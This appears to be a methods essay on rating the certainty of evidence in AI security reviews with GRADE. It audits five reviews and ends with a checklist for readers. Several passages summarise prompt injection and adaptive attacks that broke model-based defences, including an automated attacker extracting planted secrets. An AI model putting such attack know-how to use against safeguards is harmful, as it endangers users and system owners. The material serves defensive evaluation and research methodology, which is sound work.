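GRADE is a scheme for rating how certain a body of evidence is. Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately as high, moderate, low or very low. In medicine, randomised trials usually start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons: flaws in the studies, inconsistent results, evidence that doesn't quite match the question, imprecision, and publication bias. They lower it by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one. For suspected publication bias they normally lower it by only one, because it is so hard to establish.

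Suppose ten randomised experiments test whether a warning label helps office workers recognise phishing emails. The certainty of the evidence starts at high. Two other teams announced similar experiments but never published them, so the reviewer lowers the rating to moderate. The average effect is also imprecise, so the reviewer lowers the rating again, to low. The reviewer should then conclude that the label "may help". At moderate certainty, the usual wording would be "probably helps".

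In GRADE, different kinds of missing evidence belong under different headings. Unpublished studies count as publication bias, while a 3% result that the doctoral student left out of a published paper counts as a flaw in that study. There is no separate heading for paywalled reports, so the reviewer has to explain how they affected the rating. The reviewer can draw the reasons from a ROB-ME judgement, but shouldn't lower the rating twice for the same gap.

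GRADE's starting levels suit studies of people, and AI security has no agreed equivalent for attacks on a benchmark. A reviewer who adapts the scheme should say so. Suppose twenty defence papers start at high. They lose one level because their evaluations used weak attacks, another because the test images were small photographs when the question concerns medical scans, and a third because failures probably went unpublished. The evidence that these defences work then has very low certainty. Evidence that a particular defence fails can be much stronger, because one confirmed attack within the threat model is enough to show it.

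Even in medicine, many reviewers don't use GRADE. *Methodological Quality of Systematic Reviews on Platelet-Rich Plasma Therapy for Osteoarthritis* found that only six of 31 reviews used it to rate certainty, and those six did not fully report how they judged each heading.

### An audit of five recent reviews

Five reviews from 2025 and 2026 show how reviewers in and near AI security handle missing evidence. *Strategies for protection against adversarial attacks in AI models* (Shayea, Zabil and colleagues, 2025) covers 51 papers on defences. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) covers attacks and defences that use diffusion models, which generate images or text by removing noise step by step. Of the other three, which were mentioned earlier in connection with searching, one covers the security of AI agents and two cover the use of AI in security work.

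| Review | Sources searched | Preprints | Reports not obtained | Re-tests recorded | Bias tested | An admitted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* | Six, including arXiv | Unclear: arXiv searched, but papers described as peer-reviewed | No count in methods text | No | No | Publication bias may make defences look too effective |
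| *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* | Four | 52 excluded | 14 | No | No | Evidence from practice left out |
| Shayea and colleagues | Four | No | No count in methods text | No | No | No objective measure of defence |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Six, including arXiv and OpenReview, plus conference proceedings | No rule against them | No count in methods text | No | No | Not a systematic review |
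| *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* | Six, including arXiv | Only with ten citations, apart from three exceptions | No line in selection table | No | No | Some work in other languages missed |

"No" in the re-test and bias columns means the methods section does not describe the step. The missing bias tests matter less than the missing re-tests, since funnel plots rarely suit benchmark results. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* has the closest substitute for re-tests, as it considers whether researchers had tried each attack on defended models. This helps readers judge attacks, but it doesn't show which defences later failed.

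In the review of AI agents, the admission about publication bias had little effect on how the results are presented. A table of defences lists their reported performance as "High", "Effective", "Significant" or "95%+", with no column for later tests. The text includes warnings that researchers rarely test against adaptive attackers and that filters do worse against them, but many readers will consult only the table.

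The same reviewers warn that databases may not have fully indexed papers from the last quarter of 2024 onwards, a period covering 15 of the review's 36 months. One of their main findings is that only four of 85 papers (4.7%) concern attacks on an agent's actions, such as misuse of its tools. If the search missed ten such papers, the share would be about 15%. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. They report 3.9 attack papers for each defence paper, based on 47 and 12, but later count 17 defence papers, which would make the ratio 2.8. Their percentages for study quality fit a total of 87 papers rather than 85.

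*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* makes a stronger claim, that no existing system combines detailed analysis of a program's structure, testing that adapts to results, and learning from security engineers' decisions. One inaccessible paper or excluded preprint could disprove this. Its author, Michael Wienczkowski, explains why he excluded preprints, but his abstract still makes the claim about all existing systems. It would be more accurate to say that he found no such system in 55 peer-reviewed studies. He also cites some excluded works in the conclusion because they support it. This is risky unless a reviewer looks equally hard for excluded works that don't support it.

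Wienczkowski counts the 14 papers he couldn't open among the full-text exclusions, although nobody had assessed their full text. The stated exclusions add up to 179 of 213 papers, which leaves 34, but he reports 39. He also calculated "inter-rater agreement" by extracting data from ten studies a second time himself, so the high score measures only his own consistency.

Shayea and colleagues read 628 full texts and excluded 577, saying only that these did not meet the inclusion criteria. The methods section lists four databases, but the abstract leaves out Scopus, which supplied 545 of the 1,988 records. Shayea and colleagues say that the field needs an objective measure of how well defences work, but also that their results will help people design "optimal" AI security. Without such a measure, readers can use the review to find options but not to choose the best one.

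Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted their claims by calling their work a narrative review in the abstract. They explain that only four papers used diffusion models to attack language models, too few to justify the full systematic procedure. They also published a log with a reason for every exclusion. However, the abstract describes fifty papers in four research areas plus 14 others, while the methods section includes those 14 in the fifty, leaving 36 in the four areas.

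The review of security alerts goes furthest in reporting what is missing. It sorts studies by whether researchers tested a system in real operations, on public benchmarks, or on limited or artificial data. Few studies tested in real operations, so the review's main conclusion is that the field has many sophisticated systems but little evidence that they work in practice. Its weak point is the ten-citation rule for preprints, which probably removes more failures than successes because a report of a failed system is unlikely to collect ten citations quickly.

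### One conclusion, three states of the evidence

Suppose a reviewer has collected 20 defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. The reviewer's draft concludes that "current defences are highly effective and reduce attack success to near zero." The right replacement for this conclusion depends on who has tested the defences and how.

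If only the original authors have tested them, the reviewer could write:

> All 20 defences have reported attack success rates near zero. Most were tested on a fixed list of known attacks, and we found no independent tests. We do not know whether any of these defences would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

The second version fits evidence like that in *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences. They blame the misleading original figures partly on the common practice of reusing attack prompts written for earlier models.

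> Other researchers have re-tested 12 of the 20 defences. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original papers had reported rates near zero. Nobody has re-tested the other eight. We advise against relying on any of the 20 as the only protection.

The third version is for evidence that one type of defence has held. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that changed its approach over hundreds of rounds to make a model reveal planted secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the surrounding software checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

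> Defences that rely on the model to detect an attack have failed against an adaptive attacker. A filter outside the model let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks by one automated attacker. We recommend this kind of filter for blocking known secrets in text replies. We have no evidence about other attackers, or about harmful actions that a system takes before it replies.

The third version gives the count and leaves out the percentage because the 15,000 attacks all came from one automated attacker and weren't a random sample of real attacks. If they had been, the true leak rate would probably be below 0.02%. The same team also set up the filter and ran the attacks, so a re-test by another team would strengthen the recommendation.

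A defence that survives a re-test can still be poorly tested. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a preliminary re-test of Progent, a system of rules that limits which tools an agent may use. The attack succeeded 4.2% of the time before it was adapted and 2.6% afterwards, with a sample size of three. Since an adaptive attack should do at least as well as an ordinary one, the drop suggests either chance or a poorly adapted attack. The reviewer could write that one small re-test did not break Progent, but could not conclude that Progent withstands adaptive attacks.

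### What happened when others repeated ten reviews

Full disclosure should let other people repeat a review. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) checked whether it does. From 300 health reviews published in November 2020, they selected ten that were unusually well reported and had small meta-analyses. Each gave its full search strings, the number of records found and the data for its first meta-analysis, which could include no more than ten studies.

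Two information specialists, each with more than 25 years' experience, repeated the searches without knowing the original counts. Two other researchers read the full texts, extracted the data and recalculated the first meta-analysis in each review, also without seeing the original results.

The specialists could run 45 of the 46 searches. The original reviewers had reported the number of records for 43 searches. The first specialist's count differed from theirs by more than 10% in 25 of these (58%), and the second specialist's in 21 (49%). The two specialists' counts differed from each other by more than 10% in 14 of 45 searches. Hamilton and colleagues attribute most of the differences to errors in the search strings, unreported limits, and different platforms or default settings.

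Selecting papers went better, with the new team disagreeing with the original reviewers on 13 of 185 full texts, sometimes because the published inclusion criteria were ambiguous. The data were less consistent, and 19 of 46 study results differed for reasons other than software. Some of the original reviewers had not explained which result they would take from a paper that contained several. AI security reviewers face the same choice whenever a paper reports several attacks.

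At first, eight of the ten meta-analyses differed from the original by more than 10%, either in the average or in the width of its confidence interval. One lost statistical significance because the new team, given incomplete instructions, had wrongly excluded a study. After the investigators corrected their own errors and resolved other discrepancies, five still differed by more than 10%, but none had changed direction or significance.

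This is reassuring about health reviews that are reported this well, but ten is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of meaningful changes runs from 0% to 28%. Two conclusions changed when the investigators made different choices about uncertain data, with one average losing statistical significance and another reversing direction. The new team also didn't repeat the first screening of titles and abstracts, so it couldn't detect studies missed at that stage.

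A repeated review can agree with the original and still be wrong. If failed defences were never published, a second team using the same databases would miss them too. If both teams copy the original figure of 68% for a defence and ignore the later figure of 3%, their averages will match. Agreement shows that the procedure is repeatable, but checking the result requires new searches and re-testing the defences.

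### Keeping a review alive

A living review is one that its authors update as new evidence arrives. This makes sense for AI security, where a defence can fail very soon after publication. The attacks on the ICLR 2018 defences, for example, were public before the conference. The reviewers of AI agents also suggest that a living review may suit their subject better.

*LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a living meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching, shows what an update should contain so that readers can see what changed as well as the latest average. It reports adding five studies with nine results since Version 5, removing one study, and repeating the analysis of publication bias, which put the probability of bias at 27%.

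*AutoAnalysis* automates more of the process and reruns its bias tests as papers arrive. It gives the date of its latest run, 26 October 2026, and warns that the results may change. A living review needs this date because two people can cite the same review for different conclusions. Old versions should also remain available so that readers can check what an earlier citation referred to.

Labour is the main expense of keeping a review up to date. Waseda University's list of papers on adversarial examples gained 2,806 entries in its first year. Screening them at 30 seconds each would take about 23 hours. If 140 were relevant and each took two hours to read and record, that would add 280 hours. Checking 60 older defences for re-tests every three months, at ten minutes each, would add another 40. The total is about nine working weeks a year, and someone has to fund that work long after the authors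 have received credit for publishing the first version.

The authors can save time by updating only the record of re-tests. In the example above, this would take 40 hours a year plus the time to read any new attacks. If re-tests appear evenly through the year, a record updated every three months will include each one after about six weeks on average, compared with six months for an annual update. The authors should also revise the conclusion at once if someone breaks a defence the review recommends. If nobody can commit to this work, the review should give a date after which readers should recheck its recommendations.

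### Questions for a reader with an hour

These questions are for a review that recommends a defence or claims that a type of defence works. The questions whose answers should most change a reader's trust come first. For a review that only lists methods, the first and third questions matter less.

1. **Has anyone other than the inventors attacked the recommended defences? (20 minutes)** Pick the two or three defences that matter most to the conclusion and search for later papers that cite them. If a valid attack has broken one and the review doesn't mention it, don't rely on the recommendation. If nobody has re-tested them, treat the claimed accuracy as an upper limit.
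2. **Could the missing reports reverse the conclusion? (10 minutes)** Find the numbers sought and not obtained, and work out the result if every missing report had gone the other way. If the review has no such numbers, trust its percentages less and its claims that something doesn't exist least of all.
3. **Did the reviewers look where failures would be? (5 minutes)** A search of journals and conference proceedings alone will miss many failed defences. This should greatly reduce trust in a success rate, but only slightly in a list of methods.
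4. **Does the abstract reflect the limitations? (5 minutes)** If the reviewers admit that defences may look too effective but still call them effective in the abstract, believe the admission.
5. **Do the numbers match the original papers? (12 minutes)** Look up two studies in the data table and check the threat model, the attack and the result. One serious mistake is a reason to check more. If there is no data table, you can use the review to find papers but shouldn't rely on its averages.
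6. **Do the counts add up? (4 minutes)** Subtract the exclusions at each stage. A small error may be harmless, but it suggests that nobody checked the figures carefully.
7. **When was the last search, and did the reviewers register a protocol before it? (4 minutes)** An old search matters more if the first question turned up new attacks. The lack of a protocol is a mild warning, because careful reviewers in computing often don't register one.
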